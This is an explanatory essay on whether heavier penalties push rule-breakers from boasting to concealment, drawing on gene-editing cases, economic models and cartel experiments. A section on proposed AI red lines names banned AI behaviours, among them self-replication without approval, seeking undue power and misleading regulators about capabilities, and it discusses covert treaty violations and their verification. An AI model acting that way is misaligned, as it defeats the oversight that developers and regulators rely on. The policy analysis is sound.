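# How harsher sanctions turn boastful violators into concealers

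## Breaches that announce themselves, and the claim that penalties silence them

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in a promotional YouTube video that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, as Scientific American's *Chinese Scientist Claims First Gene-Edited Babies Born* reported. An athlete who takes a banned drug also breaks a rule, but tells almost nobody and may time the doses to avoid a positive test. One explanation for the difference is that people break rules openly only while punishment is unlikely or mild, and that a credible penalty makes a rational violator hide.

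If that is right, it matters to anyone who drafts a prohibition, because violations that are easy to see today may become hard to see once the law punishes them. A self-revealing breach is a violation that becomes known because the violator announces it. He Jiankui's breach nearly fits this definition. He had hired a public relations specialist, according to Science's *the untold story of the circle of trust* (2019), but a reporter published the story some hours before his own videos appeared, according to Quartz's *The Crispr baby news was carefully orchestrated PR*. The publicity benefit is what a violator gains from others knowing of the act: fame, investment, customers, or credit for doing something first. The penalty is everything the violator loses once an authority learns of the breach and punishes it, including a ban from research or the loss of a market as well as a fine or a prison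 term.

### Five responses to a prohibition

Boasting and hiding are not the only options open to someone who wants to do a forbidden thing. There are at least five.

- Announce the act. The violator goes ahead and tells the public, for the sake of the publicity benefit.
- Stay silent. The violator goes ahead and does not announce it, but makes no special effort to hide it either.
- Hide it actively. The violator spends money or effort to lower the chance that anyone finds out, which is detection avoidance. The sums can be very large: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for states that spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks.
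- Ask permission, or move to a laxer place. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov took the first course when he said that he would not implant edited embryos without regulatory approval, as Scientific American's *Russian “CRISPR Baby” Scientist Has Started Editing Genes in Human Eggs* reported.
- Give up. The would-be violator does not commit the breach at all because of the penalty. Only this response is deterrence.

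Keeping quiet about a breach is easier than actively hiding it. Anyone can stop issuing press releases overnight, but laying false trails takes money, skill and usually accomplices, which is itself a reason not to go ahead. The two also call for different policing, because a routine inspection may well find a breach that nobody has bothered to hide, while several inspections may miss one that somebody has worked to hide.

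Publicity doesn't prove a breach, either. Rebrikov told journalists about a plan that he had made conditional on approval, so he had not broken the rule in question. And a fall in one country's statistics may only mean that violators have moved abroad.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting penalties to produce silence runs as follows.

1. Violators announce their breaches because publicity pays.
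2. Announcing a breach makes punishment nearly certain, since it hands the authority both the act and the name.
3. A larger penalty therefore weighs most on the violators who announce.
4. So, as the penalty grows, violators stop announcing and fall silent.

The third premise depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty times the probability that the authority imposes it. Suppose a violator who announces a breach has a 95 percent chance of being punished and one who stays silent has a 10 percent chance. Adding $1 million to the fine then adds $950,000 to the expected penalty for announcing but only $100,000 for staying silent. With a large enough fine, the difference between the two expected penalties will exceed any fixed benefit from publicity. Economists use formal models to make this comparison exact.

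Each premise has exceptions. Some people break a law to get arrested because they want the publicity of a trial, and a harsher penalty may make announcing the breach more valuable to them. The second premise fails wherever the authority lacks the jurisdiction, evidence or will to punish. A fine that no one expects the government to collect doesn't increase the expected penalty, however large it is.

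The bigger problem is that a step is missing between the third premise and the fourth. The premises show that a growing penalty makes announcing a violation worse than staying silent, but not that staying silent is better than giving up the violation. A silent violator loses the benefit of publicity and still risks punishment, which gets worse as the penalty rises. The only benefit left is whatever the act is worth when nobody knows about it.

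A scientist who breaks a rule purely to become famous gains nothing from doing it in secret, so a penalty heavy enough to stop the announcement should stop the act as well. The claim that penalties lead to concealment is therefore weaker the more completely the desire for publicity explains the breach. Concealment is more likely when the violator mainly wanted something else and publicity was a bonus. The doping athlete is the clearest example, since the medal is worth having only if the drug use stays secret. A company that wants a more capable product than its rivals may be in a similar position, because it can sell the product without explaining how it made it.

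Some writers doubt that even the fame-seekers would give up. *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, a paper published while He Jiankui was under investigation and facing fines and prison, describes greater criminal sanctions as unlikely to deter rogue embryo editors. His case is weak support for that view, because he was the first to do what he did. No earlier sentence could have warned him, and his conduct reveals little about how the next scientist would respond to seeing him punished.

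### AI red lines

The same argument now applies to proposals to regulate artificial intelligence. An AI red line is a proposed absolute ban on an AI behaviour or use that its proponents judge too dangerous to permit. An early list appeared in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists. It named five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, and mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these. In March 2025, members of a World Economic Forum council published nine candidates in *AI red lines*, including bans on breaking into computer systems and on impersonating a human.

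Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, then took the idea to governments. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks states to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jennifer Doudna, who helped to develop the gene-editing tool that He Jiankui used. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but it gives examples:

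- No one may delegate the authority to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system.
- No one may use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.
- No one may develop or deploy AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization.

The nuclear and surveillance examples forbid uses, or things people do with AI, while the replication example forbids a behaviour of the system itself. The difference affects what a penalty can achieve. According to the World Economic Forum group, governments would typically punish a forbidden use after the fact, as they punish other human conduct, while a forbidden behaviour may also call for design requirements before release. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, goes further, arguing that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviours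 that lead to an irreversible loss of human control, so developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross the line.

That position is more persuasive about the system than about the company. A fine cannot influence software, but it can influence what a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, decides to build and how carefully it tests it. However, the developer may not know that it has committed a breach. On whether developers can prove that current language models will stay within a red line, the OECD post says "probably they cannot". A company that is unaware of a breach can neither announce it nor hide it. The four premises begin to apply only when its staff find out, and a heavy penalty for known breaches could make the company less keen to look.

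### Why self-revealing breaches look cheap to police

Enforcing a ban is easy when violators publicize what they have done, because the authority can learn of it from the news, without inspectors inside laboratories or access to trade secrets. Most of the expense of verification, the work of checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, comes from violators who keep quiet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* distinguishes overt from covert violations and concentrates on the covert ones.

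*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that governments would settle for less expensive checks on AI than on nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a lower priority, though the gap might narrow as the dangers became more pressing. The gap may have begun to narrow. In September 2026 more than twenty political leaders signed a statement that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for independent evaluation of models before release, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and work towards an international institution that could enable verification. Incident reporting, unlike outside evaluation, depends largely on a company's candour, so it is the part of the plan that a harsh penalty could damage.

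Outsiders currently learn about dangerous capabilities mostly from the developers. "The companies set, measure, and judge their own limits", according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a civil-society appeal for independent auditors and an authority with power to enforce rules. The companies' present openness is weak evidence of how they would behave under a treaty with serious penalties, because it developed without any worldwide penalty for crossing a red line. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. In late November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to work towards a common framework, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up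 guardrails for AI* (2026). Deen (2026) judged in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN talks on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples, had meanwhile reached a dead end.

Research on verification has mostly not addressed whether penalties lead violators to hide their breaches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts enforcement outside its scope. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at detection and leaves open what response would deter violators. It also lists active concealment among the subjects it has not investigated enough. Separating verification from enforcement is reasonable, but it treats the number of hidden breaches as a given, when the penalty may partly determine it.

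### The observation problem

It is hard to establish whether penalties push violators into secrecy, because successful concealment leaves no record. Suppose ten laboratories a year announce a forbidden experiment, Parliament introduces a prison sentence, and the following year only two announce one. The other eight may have stopped, carried on in secret or moved abroad. The public record would contain two breaches in each case, so the drop fits both a minister's claim that the law works and a critic's claim that it has driven the practice underground.

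Counting the concealers whom the authorities catch does not show whether penalties increase concealment. Those caught may be clumsier, poorer or fewer than those who stay hidden. If catches rise after a penalty is introduced, more people may be hiding their breaches, or inspectors may have become better at finding them.

Even a secret shared by many people may not come out. Science reported that He Jiankui's publicist later listed five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing before it became public. *Making sense of it all*, an ethical analysis of the affair, attributes such silence partly to a norm among scientists and partly to practical barriers, such as the lack of an obvious body to which a researcher could report gene editing abroad. In some fields, physical traces make breaches easier to detect. A large enough computing facility, for example, is hard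 to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on one analysis showing that outsiders can detect a facility with the power of 10,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, but that analysis does not establish how small a facility would have to be to escape notice.

Researchers have found partial ways to study hidden breaches. Economists work out what a rational violator would do at each level of penalty, which requires no data on such breaches, but their answers are only as reliable as their assumptions. Experimenters create artificial situations where they can see every choice, including those that participants hide from whoever punishes them. Statisticians studying real people and firms look for a second measure of the same conduct that the violator does not control. Historians can wait for archives, defectors and inspectors to reveal what governments that came under monitoring once hid. In sport, researchers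 can use anonymous surveys and blood data to estimate drug use without relying on failed tests. So few people edit embryos that an observer can follow them by name and see what they did after a court punished one of them. What AI developers disclose now, and the consequences they face for it, provide a baseline from before any severe penalty is introduced.

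## Economic models of announcing, hiding and obeying

The economic analysis of punishment largely goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. He wrote this expected utility as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, Y is the income from the offence, and U is the value the person puts on an income. Becker counted income as "monetary plus psychic", so Y can include fame as well as cash. He denied that the approach requires offenders to have perfect knowledge or to calculate at lightning speed.

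On these assumptions, raising either p or f makes an offence less attractive. Which matters more depends on the offender's taste for risk. A risk-neutral offender responds only to the expected penalty, so a 50 percent chance of losing $2,000 deters as much as a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000. Police and courts are expensive, while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. The cheapest way to deter such offenders is therefore to catch very few and fine those few enormously. Becker mentioned a possible obstacle, that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict.

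In this model the state's spending on police and courts determines how likely a conviction is, and the offender takes that likelihood as given, though real violators can change it. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) argued that theories of law enforcement had largely ignored offenders' efforts to avoid getting caught. A longer sentence for securities fraud discourages fraud, but it also gives the remaining fraudsters a reason to hide it more carefully. Sanchirico wrote, "The greater the penalty, that is, the more imperative the cover-up." He regarded the resources used for covering up as pure waste for society and argued that penalties for the cover-up itself invite a further cover-up.

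A violator can also raise the chance of punishment, by announcing the breach. To compare boasting with hiding, a model has to offer both.

### A model with four choices

The small model below is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from any of the economists cited. It leaves out two of the options open to a would-be violator, asking permission and moving to a laxer country. The remaining four depend on six quantities. The act is worth b to the violator even if nobody hears of it, and publicity adds r. The penalty is F. The authority catches a silent violator with probability p and an actively hiding one with the lower probability q, and hiding costs c. The payoffs are:

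- Announce: b + r − F
- Stay silent: b − pF
- Hide: b − c − qF
- Obey: 0

Punishment is certain after an announcement, the violator is risk-neutral, and the violator keeps b even after paying the penalty.

A violator does better by announcing than by staying silent when b + r − F > b − pF, which simplifies to r > (1 − p)F. Because b cancels, the value of the act itself doesn't affect whether a violator who is going ahead anyway talks about it. That choice depends only on whether the value of the publicity exceeds the expected extra punishment it brings.

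This does not yet show that a rising penalty ever produces secrecy, because the violator may prefer to give up. The penalty to look at is F = b + r, where announcing pays exactly nothing. If silence still pays something at that point, then b − p(b + r) is positive, and the violator will fall silent before giving up. If silence pays nothing there, it is never the best choice. At higher penalties it loses money. At lower ones announcing is better, since each dollar off the penalty is worth a full dollar to someone who announces and only p dollars to someone who stays silent. The same reasoning applies to active hiding. So there is a range of penalties that produces secrecy only if

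b > p(b + r), or b − c > q(b + r).

Dividing the first condition by b + r turns its left side into b/(b + r), the share of the total benefit that remains when nobody knows about the act. Silence can replace openness only if this share is larger than the chance of getting caught while silent. If 80 percent of the benefit is publicity and the authority catches 30 percent of silent violators, no penalty will make the violator continue in secret.

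### A fame-seeker and a profit-seeker

Suppose the authority catches 30 percent of silent violators and 10 percent of those who hide, and hiding costs, say, $3 million.

The first example is a scientist who wants to be famous. The act is worth only 1 to her in private, but publicity would bring another 9. She announces at any penalty up to 10 and gives up the act beyond that. At a penalty of 10, silence would leave her with 1 − 3 = −2, and hiding would leave her with 1 − 3 − 1 = −3. Both are worse than giving up, so she never chooses either. With the same desire for fame, she would turn to secrecy only if the act were worth more than about 3.9 to her in private.

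If a company gains 10 from committing the act in private and another 4 from publicizing it, its best choice changes three times as the penalty rises.

| Penalty | Payoff from announcing | Payoff from silence | Payoff from hiding | Best choice | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 8.5 | 6.5 | Announce | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 | Stay silent | 3 |
| 20 | −6 | 4 | 5 | Hide | 2 |
| 50 | −36 | −5 | 2 | Hide | 5 |
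| 80 | −66 | −14 | −1 | Obey | 0 |

The exact switching points come from setting neighbouring payoffs equal. The company announces up to a penalty of about 5.7, which is r/(1 − p). It then stays silent up to 15, which is c/(p − q), because cutting the risk by 20 percentage points is worth the cost of 3 only above that level. It hides up to 70, which is (b − c)/q, and obeys above that. A legislature that raised the penalty from 5 to 20 would reduce the company's expected penalty from 5 to 2, and would have to raise the penalty to 50 to bring the expected penalty back to 5.

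The silent stage does not always occur. If hiding cost only 1, the company would go straight from announcing to hiding once the penalty reached about 5.6. Cheap concealment therefore removes the stage at which routine inspections are most useful.

Together, the two violators show how far the public record can mislead. If there are fifty such scientists and fifty such companies, all of them announce at a penalty of 5, and the authority learns of 100 breaches. At a penalty of 20, the scientists stop, the companies all hide, and the authority catches about five of them. Known breaches fall by 95 percent, although actual breaches fall by only half.

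Better detection closes the gap between the two types. If the authority caught 80 percent of silent companies and 60 percent of hiding ones, secrecy would never be the company's best choice. It would announce at penalties up to 14 and obey above that, just as the scientist switches at 10. A penalty of 15 would then be enough to make the company obey, where otherwise the penalty must exceed 70. Becker's model implies the opposite policy, which saves money on enforcement by combining a low chance of conviction with a fine large enough to make up for it. That policy fails when violators can hide, because a large fine encourages hiding, which lowers the chance of conviction further.

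A legislature may sometimes want people to be discreet. *What You Don't See Can't Hurt You* (Curry and Mongrain, 2004) offers this as an explanation for why laws on drugs, gambling and prostitution often ban an activity outright but punish it lightly. In its example, an onlooker would pay $100 for a drug user to stop altogether and $40 for the user to do it out of sight. The user would need $120 to stop and $30 to do it out of sight. Since $40 is more than $30 but $100 is less than $120, the efficient outcome is private drug use. A mild penalty can bring this about if the police are much more likely to catch people in public. The argument depends on the harm coming from the sight of the act, so it does not apply to acts that are just as dangerous in private.

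### Why a higher penalty cannot increase offending in this model

In the model, the harsher law makes the violation less attractive even though the expected penalty falls. When the penalty rises from 5 to 20, the company saves 3 in expected penalties but loses publicity worth 4 and pays 3 to hide, so its payoff drops from 9 to 5.

For any numbers, a higher penalty does not lead anyone to start offending. It lowers the payoffs from announcing, staying silent and hiding, and leaves the payoff from obeying at zero. Someone who preferred to obey at the lower penalty will therefore still prefer to obey at the higher one.

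Stanley (1995), in *Radar Detectors, Fixed and Variable Costs of Crime*, proved the same result for an offender who can choose any level of spending on concealment and has one chance to commit a crime. Whatever the offender would spend on hiding under the high penalty, they could also spend under the low penalty, with the same chance of getting caught and a smaller loss if caught. Their best plan under the low penalty must therefore be at least as good as their best plan under the high one. Stanley also pointed out that the expected penalty may rise or fall, as it does for the company in the table.

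Concealment can still be a reason to keep penalties down. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, examined offenders who pay to lower their chance of getting caught. He concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, because what offenders spend on hiding is a loss to society even when the number of offences stays the same. In the illustration, when the penalty rises from 14 to 50, the company still commits the violation but wastes 3 on concealment, which cuts the chance of catching it from 30 percent to 10 percent.

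However, the same increase stops other violators. At a penalty of 14, staying silent costs 4.2 on average. At 50, the cheapest way to offend is to hide, which costs 3 plus an expected penalty of 5, for a total of 8. Violators who care no more about publicity than the company does, and to whom the act is worth between 4.2 and 8, will stop offending. Whether the higher penalty is worthwhile depends on how many violators it stops compared with how many it only leads to conceal more.

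In *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime*, a companion to the radar paper, Stanley (1995) connected Malik's result to an older idea from the economist George Stigler, who warned that if minor and serious crimes carry the same maximum penalty, a criminal has no reason to stop at the minor one. Stanley treated a concealed crime as a more serious version of an open one because it imposes extra costs on society. The usual practice of punishing both alike therefore gives the offender a reason to choose the worse version. One remedy is to punish concealment separately, but this raises other problems.

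### Assumptions that let offending rise

Several economists have built models in which a harsher penalty does lead to more or worse crime. Each model includes something that the four-choice model leaves out.

**Several offences for one outlay.** Stanley got the idea for his radar paper from his brother Jeff, who bought a radar detector when the penalty for speeding went up and then sped more than before. In the paper's numerical example, a driver has two occasions to speed, one worth 40 and the other worth 10. Each costs him 1 in effort. The police always catch him unless he buys a detector for 15, which cuts their chances to 30 percent. His behaviour depends on the fine as follows:

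- Below 9 he speeds on both occasions without a detector.
- From 9 to 15 he speeds once, without a detector.
- From 15 to 30 he buys the detector and speeds twice.
- From 30 to 80 he buys it and speeds once.
- Above 80 he never speeds.

Doubling the fine from 10 to 20 thus doubles the number of offences. The driver is worse off, since his net benefit falls from 29 to 21. But the price of the detector is a sunk cost, and once he has the detector, each further trip over the limit carries an expected fine of only 6 instead of 20. Stanley noted that total speeding may still fall, because some drivers will stop speeding entirely, and that a large enough fine stops everyone who can pay it. A driver with only 20 to lose would treat every fine above 20 as a fine of 20, and would still speed twice however high the legislature set the fine.

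The company in the illustration behaves the same way if it can also commit a second, smaller breach, worth 2 and of no interest to the public, and if a single payment of 3 hides both. At a penalty of 8, it commits the larger breach silently and leaves the smaller one alone, because the expected penalty of 2.4 is more than the smaller breach is worth. At a penalty of 12, it pays for concealment and commits both. A secret laboratory or a second set of accounts is likewise expensive to set up and cheap to reuse, so repeat violators are a greater worry than people who want to break a rule once.

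Many real violators choose how much to violate, whereas the four-choice model only lets them commit the breach or not. In Curry and Mongrain's model, a person decides how much of a banned good to consume and how much effort to put into hiding it. The two decisions reinforce each other, because better hiding makes extra consumption safer and more consumption makes hiding more worthwhile.

A higher penalty per unit consumed reduces consumption in their model only if each further unit of effort spent on hiding removes a smaller percentage of the remaining risk of detection, such as half, then a third, then a quarter. If the percentage grows instead, the chance of detection can fall faster than the penalty rises. The expected penalty on an extra unit of consumption then falls, and consumption rises. This might happen when someone learns a concealment technique gradually and gets poor results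 until they have mastered all of it.

Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013), in *Crime and punishment*, found a similar effect in cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices. They measured the seriousness of the offence by the overcharge, the amount by which the cartel's price exceeds the competitive price. The cartel chooses the overcharge and how much to spend on hiding. Under a leniency programme, any member can report the others in return for a lower fine.

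A higher fine makes cartel membership less valuable, so each firm has more reason to report the cartel. To keep its members, the cartel spends more on hiding, which lowers the chance of detection and makes membership attractive again. Since the authorities confiscate the current profits of any cartel they detect, the firms now also expect to keep more of each extra dollar they overcharge, so they raise the price.

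The result depends on details that a legislator can influence. The overcharge rises when the general level of the fine goes up but the fine for each additional dollar of overcharge stays the same. If the fine per additional dollar goes up instead, the overcharge falls. A higher fine also reduces the overcharge when there is no leniency programme, because a cartel under pressure has to hold its price down to stop members from undercutting one another. The perverse effect is less likely if firms can keep their illegal profits after detection, since a large overcharge then makes confessing more tempting.

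Jensen and colleagues worried that policymakers had chosen the wrong kind of increase. US guidelines set the base fine at 20 percent of the affected sales, which avoids having to calculate the overcharge but also means that the fine barely depends on it. They also cited reports of cartel members who hid their activity by using private email accounts and unregistered phones, keeping their secretaries out of it and meeting in Switzerland. Those reports make the first half of the mechanism plausible, but they do not show that prices rose as a result.

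**An authority that relaxes.** All the models so far hold the authority's effort fixed while the penalty changes. In *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, a University of Connecticut working paper, Friehe and Miceli (2016) let both sides respond. The government first sets the penalty. Offenders then choose how much to spend on hiding, and the authority simultaneously chooses how much to spend on catching them.

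Their result is that, when the penalty rises, hiding cannot by itself increase crime among people deciding whether to commit a single offence. An offender already spends on concealment up to the point where the last dollar saves exactly a dollar in expected penalty. A small change in that spending therefore doesn't alter the total cost of offending, which leaves only the direct effect of the higher penalty. Crime can rise only if the authority cuts its own effort in response, which it might do if concealment reduces what an extra inspector finds.

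Even then, a 1 percent increase in the penalty lowers the expected penalty only if the authority cuts its effort enough to reduce the chance of detection by more than 1 percent. In the illustration, a violator who values the act at 4 and has no interest in publicity obeys at a penalty of 15, because silence and hiding would each lose 0.5. If the penalty rises by a third, to 20, and the authority halves its chance of catching silent violators, to 15 percent, the expected penalty for silence falls from 4.5 to 3 and the violator goes ahead.

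Friehe and Miceli also showed why an authority might accept this. If it wants to minimize the harm from crime plus its own spending, and the penalty is a fine, a higher penalty always leaves it better off by that measure. When crime rises, the savings on enforcement exceed the additional harm. A regulator that has relied on violators to announce themselves could also end up with less enforcement and more crime, but without making that calculation. Once the announcements stop, the problem seems to have gone away, and cutting the budget for inspectors looks like an easy saving.

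Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, had earlier extended Malik's analysis to a case in which offenders' avoidance and public spending on detection reinforce each other. Under a more repressive policy, arrests fall and crimes may increase, which he called "paradoxical arithmetic". He still found it socially efficient to set the fine as high as possible if offenders' efforts to avoid detection respond more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. The best policy on economic grounds can therefore lead to more crime and fewer arrests, partly because economists of this school count the offender's gains as gains to society. People who think some acts should never happen will not share that standard.

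A violator may protect the proceeds in case of arrest instead of lowering the chance of arrest. *Too much or not enough crimes?* studies such offenders and finds that a higher maximum fine can either increase or decrease the number of crimes. It still concludes that a fine below the maximum is never optimal in that setting, in contrast to Malik's result for offenders who avoid detection.

These models show that the perverse results are possible, but not how common they are. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, found that tougher punishment and tougher enforcement can each increase crime when offenders are able to avoid detection. They also found that making legal alternatives more attractive reduces both crime and avoidance. In the illustration, if the company could take on a lawful project worth 5 only by obeying, it would give up the breach at a penalty of 20 instead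 of 70. A permit system that approves safe versions of a forbidden activity might have this effect.

### Violators who do not fit the assumptions

Violators act on the risks they perceive, which may be far from the true ones. Overconfident violators are harder to deter but easier to catch, because they see less reason to hide. Suppose the company believes its chance of getting caught while silent is 10 percent when it is really 30. It will see no point in paying for concealment and will stay silent at penalties up to 100. At a penalty of 20, its true expected penalty is 6, three times what it would have been if the company had judged the risk correctly and hidden.

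If the company instead mistakenly thinks that the authority will punish only half of the violators who announce, it keeps announcing up to a penalty of 17.5 and then switches directly to hiding. It would do the same if it were right. Misjudgement is only a limited objection to these models, however. Prison surveys suggest that most criminals are biased and may not respond to deterrence, but inmates of a German prison did respond to it in an experiment reported in *Deterrence works for criminals* (Khadjavi, 2018).

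The choice also depends on attitudes to risk, because announcing brings a certain penalty while silence and hiding are gambles. Someone who prefers risk will turn to secrecy at a lower penalty than the risk-neutral model implies, and will obey only at a higher one. Evidence in Becker's time suggested that the probability of conviction affected crime more than the severity of punishment, which he took as a sign that offenders on balance prefer risk. If he was right, a wider range of penalties produces secrecy than the model implies.

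Violators who act from conviction fall into two groups that respond in opposite ways. Some want the publicity of a trial. Suppose each additional dollar of penalty brings such a protester attention worth 90 cents. Each dollar then lowers the payoff from announcing by only 10 cents, which is no more than it lowers the payoff from hiding, so raising the penalty never makes secrecy the better choice. If the attention is worth more than a dollar, the protester's payoff rises with the penalty. This is an exception to the rule that a higher penalty cannot increase offending, and it does not depend on concealment.

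Other people of conviction care about the act itself and do not want to be martyrs. A doctor who believes that a forbidden treatment will save children may value giving it at 50 even when it is done in secret. In the illustration, that doctor would hide at penalties up to 470. People who believe strongly in the act, rather than the cause, are the most determined concealers, and they would not think of themselves as criminals.

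The last group consists of violators who cannot profit without publicity, such as a clinic that has to advertise for patients or a scientist who seeks fame. The model implies that they switch directly from announcing to obeying, but it treats publicity as all or nothing. In practice, a scientist can tell only a few colleagues and investors, or withhold the results until it is safe to claim credit.

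Suppose the fame-seeker can get half of her publicity benefit from a small circle of confidants who do not talk. The act is now worth 5.5 to her without a public announcement, and the announcement adds only 4.5. She announces up to a penalty of about 6.4, stays silent up to 15, and hides the act up to 25, whereas without the confidants she seemed certain to give it up rather than conceal it.

Confidants are also potential witnesses. If telling them raised her chance of getting caught to 60 percent if she stayed silent and 30 percent if she hid, neither would ever be her best choice, and she would again announce or obey. The switch from announcing to hiding thus depends on how well other people keep secrets, as the people around He Jiankui mostly did.

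## Experiments and statistics on punished people and firms

The models don't show how many real violators hide, how many give up, or how both numbers change with the penalty. Researchers have studied these questions in price-fixing firms, motorists, and students in laboratories. Their studies measure three things that are easy to confuse: how often people break the rule (offending), what offenders do to avoid identification (hiding), and whether anyone tells the authority (reporting).

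The offenders in these studies, such as cartel members and drunk drivers, gain nothing from publicity. The studies therefore provide evidence about whether penalties make quiet offenders hide their offenses or stop committing them, but they do not directly test whether a penalty silences someone who would otherwise boast.

### Thieves who could pay to hide

Between 2010 and 2024, economists ran three experiments on stealing with students at the German universities of Konstanz and Potsdam. Each group consisted of a potential thief, a potential victim and an enforcer. The potential thief started with 10 points and could take 5 more from the victim. A thief had a 25 percent chance of getting caught and then lost 10 points. In the first and third experiments, thieves could buy a lower risk. Each tenth of a point removed one percentage point, and 2 points brought the risk down to its minimum of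 5 percent. (The third experiment multiplied all the amounts by ten and made each point worth a tenth as much.)

At these prices, each tenth of a point spent on hiding saved a tenth of a point in expected fines, so a risk-neutral thief had no reason to prefer paying or not paying. Most thieves paid to hide. They spent an average of 1.3 to 1.7 of the possible 2 points in the first experiment and a little over half of the maximum in the third. They hid more readily than a model that counts only average earnings would imply, perhaps because they disliked risk or disliked getting caught for its own sake. Participants in the third experiment rated the maximum spending on concealment almost as inappropriate as the theft itself, at about −0.5 and −0.6 respectively on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

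The economists mainly tested whether it matters who receives the fine, and on average they found no reliable difference. In the first experiment, 50 percent stole when the fine went to the victim and 68 percent when it went to an enforcer who took part in the investigation. With only 51 potential thieves, that gap could be chance. In the third experiment, with 228 participants, the figures were 47 and 53 percent. Thieves in the first experiment also spent more on hiding when the fine went to the victim, but this did not recur in the larger experiment.

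The experiments show that many offenders will pay to hide at a stated price, but because the fine stayed the same throughout, they cannot show whether a larger fine makes more of them pay. There is also no sign that the chance to hide tempted honest people to steal. In the second experiment, where thieves could not buy a lower risk, between 76 and 85 percent of potential thieves stole, more than in either of the other two. This comparison is suggestive at best, because different students took part in different years.

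### Cartels in the laboratory

A cartel needs at least two members, and each can betray the others. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2008), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome play competing firms in pairs. In each period the two could agree to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel, and then each chose a price from 0 to 12. Ordinary competition should lead to a price of 3 and a profit of 100 each. If both charged 9, each earned 180. But if one firm cut its price to 7 while its partner stayed at 9, it earned 296 and the partner earned 20.

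Each participant played under a single legal regime. In the four main ones:

- With no law, firms could discuss prices freely.
- With a fine, the authority detected a cartel with a probability of 10 percent per period and fined each member 200. Either member could report the cartel, but paid the full fine too.
- With leniency, a member who was the only one to report paid nothing, while the partner paid 200.
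- With a reward, a sole reporter also received the partner's 200.

Leniency is cartel law's name for a self-reporting discount, a lower penalty for a violator who reports the breach before the authority finds it.

| | No law | Fine | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Share of cartels that a member reported, per period | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
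| Average price, all pairs | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

The fine cost a cartel member only 20 per period on average, while each member of a pair that kept to the best joint price earned an extra 80. Collusion was still profitable, but the share of pairs in a cartel fell by well over a third. Like the thieves in Germany, the participants reacted to possible punishment more strongly than its average cost would justify.

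The surviving cartels, however, charged more than cartels did when there was no law. Some of this was selection, because with no law many pairs formed a cartel only so that one of them could cheat immediately. The more surprising cause was the option to report the cartel to the authority. Under the plain fine, members whose partner had cheated reported the cartel 29 percent of the time, although doing so cost them 200. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option in an extra treatment in Rome, the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6. The threat of being reported had discouraged members from cheating. In another treatment, participants never met the same partner twice, so they could gain nothing from a reputation for toughness. They reported cheats even more often, which suggests they acted from anger or principle rather than strategy.

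In the experiment, the fine deterred many pairs from colluding and made those that still colluded more disciplined, two effects that a count of cartels would not separate. These effects roughly cancelled out. Average prices were slightly higher with the fine than with no law, though the difference is only weakly significant. This result fits poorly with the model by Jensen and colleagues, in which a larger fine makes a cartel lower its price when there is no leniency programme. But that model concerns raising an existing fine, whereas the experiment introduced a fine where there had been none.

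Prices also rose among pairs that were not in a cartel, from 3.5 with no law to 4.2 with a fine. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that some pairs colluded tacitly, raising prices without the discussion that would have exposed them to a fine. Nobody could pay for concealment, so this is the closest the experiment comes to showing violators hiding. If they are right, the fine shifted some of the harm into a form the law didn't reach.

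Under leniency, cartel members had to fear being reported by their partners. Of the members who undercut their partner, 70 percent also secretly reported the cartel before the partner could see the new price, while almost none did so under the plain fine. Such betrayal destroyed trust for a long time. Pairs almost never re-formed a cartel after a member had cheated and reported under leniency, whereas close to 40 percent of convicted cartels re-formed immediately under the plain fine. The very high cartel price in the table is partly an artefact, because members who cheated usually ended the cartel by reporting it, so prices during the price war that followed were not counted as cartel prices.

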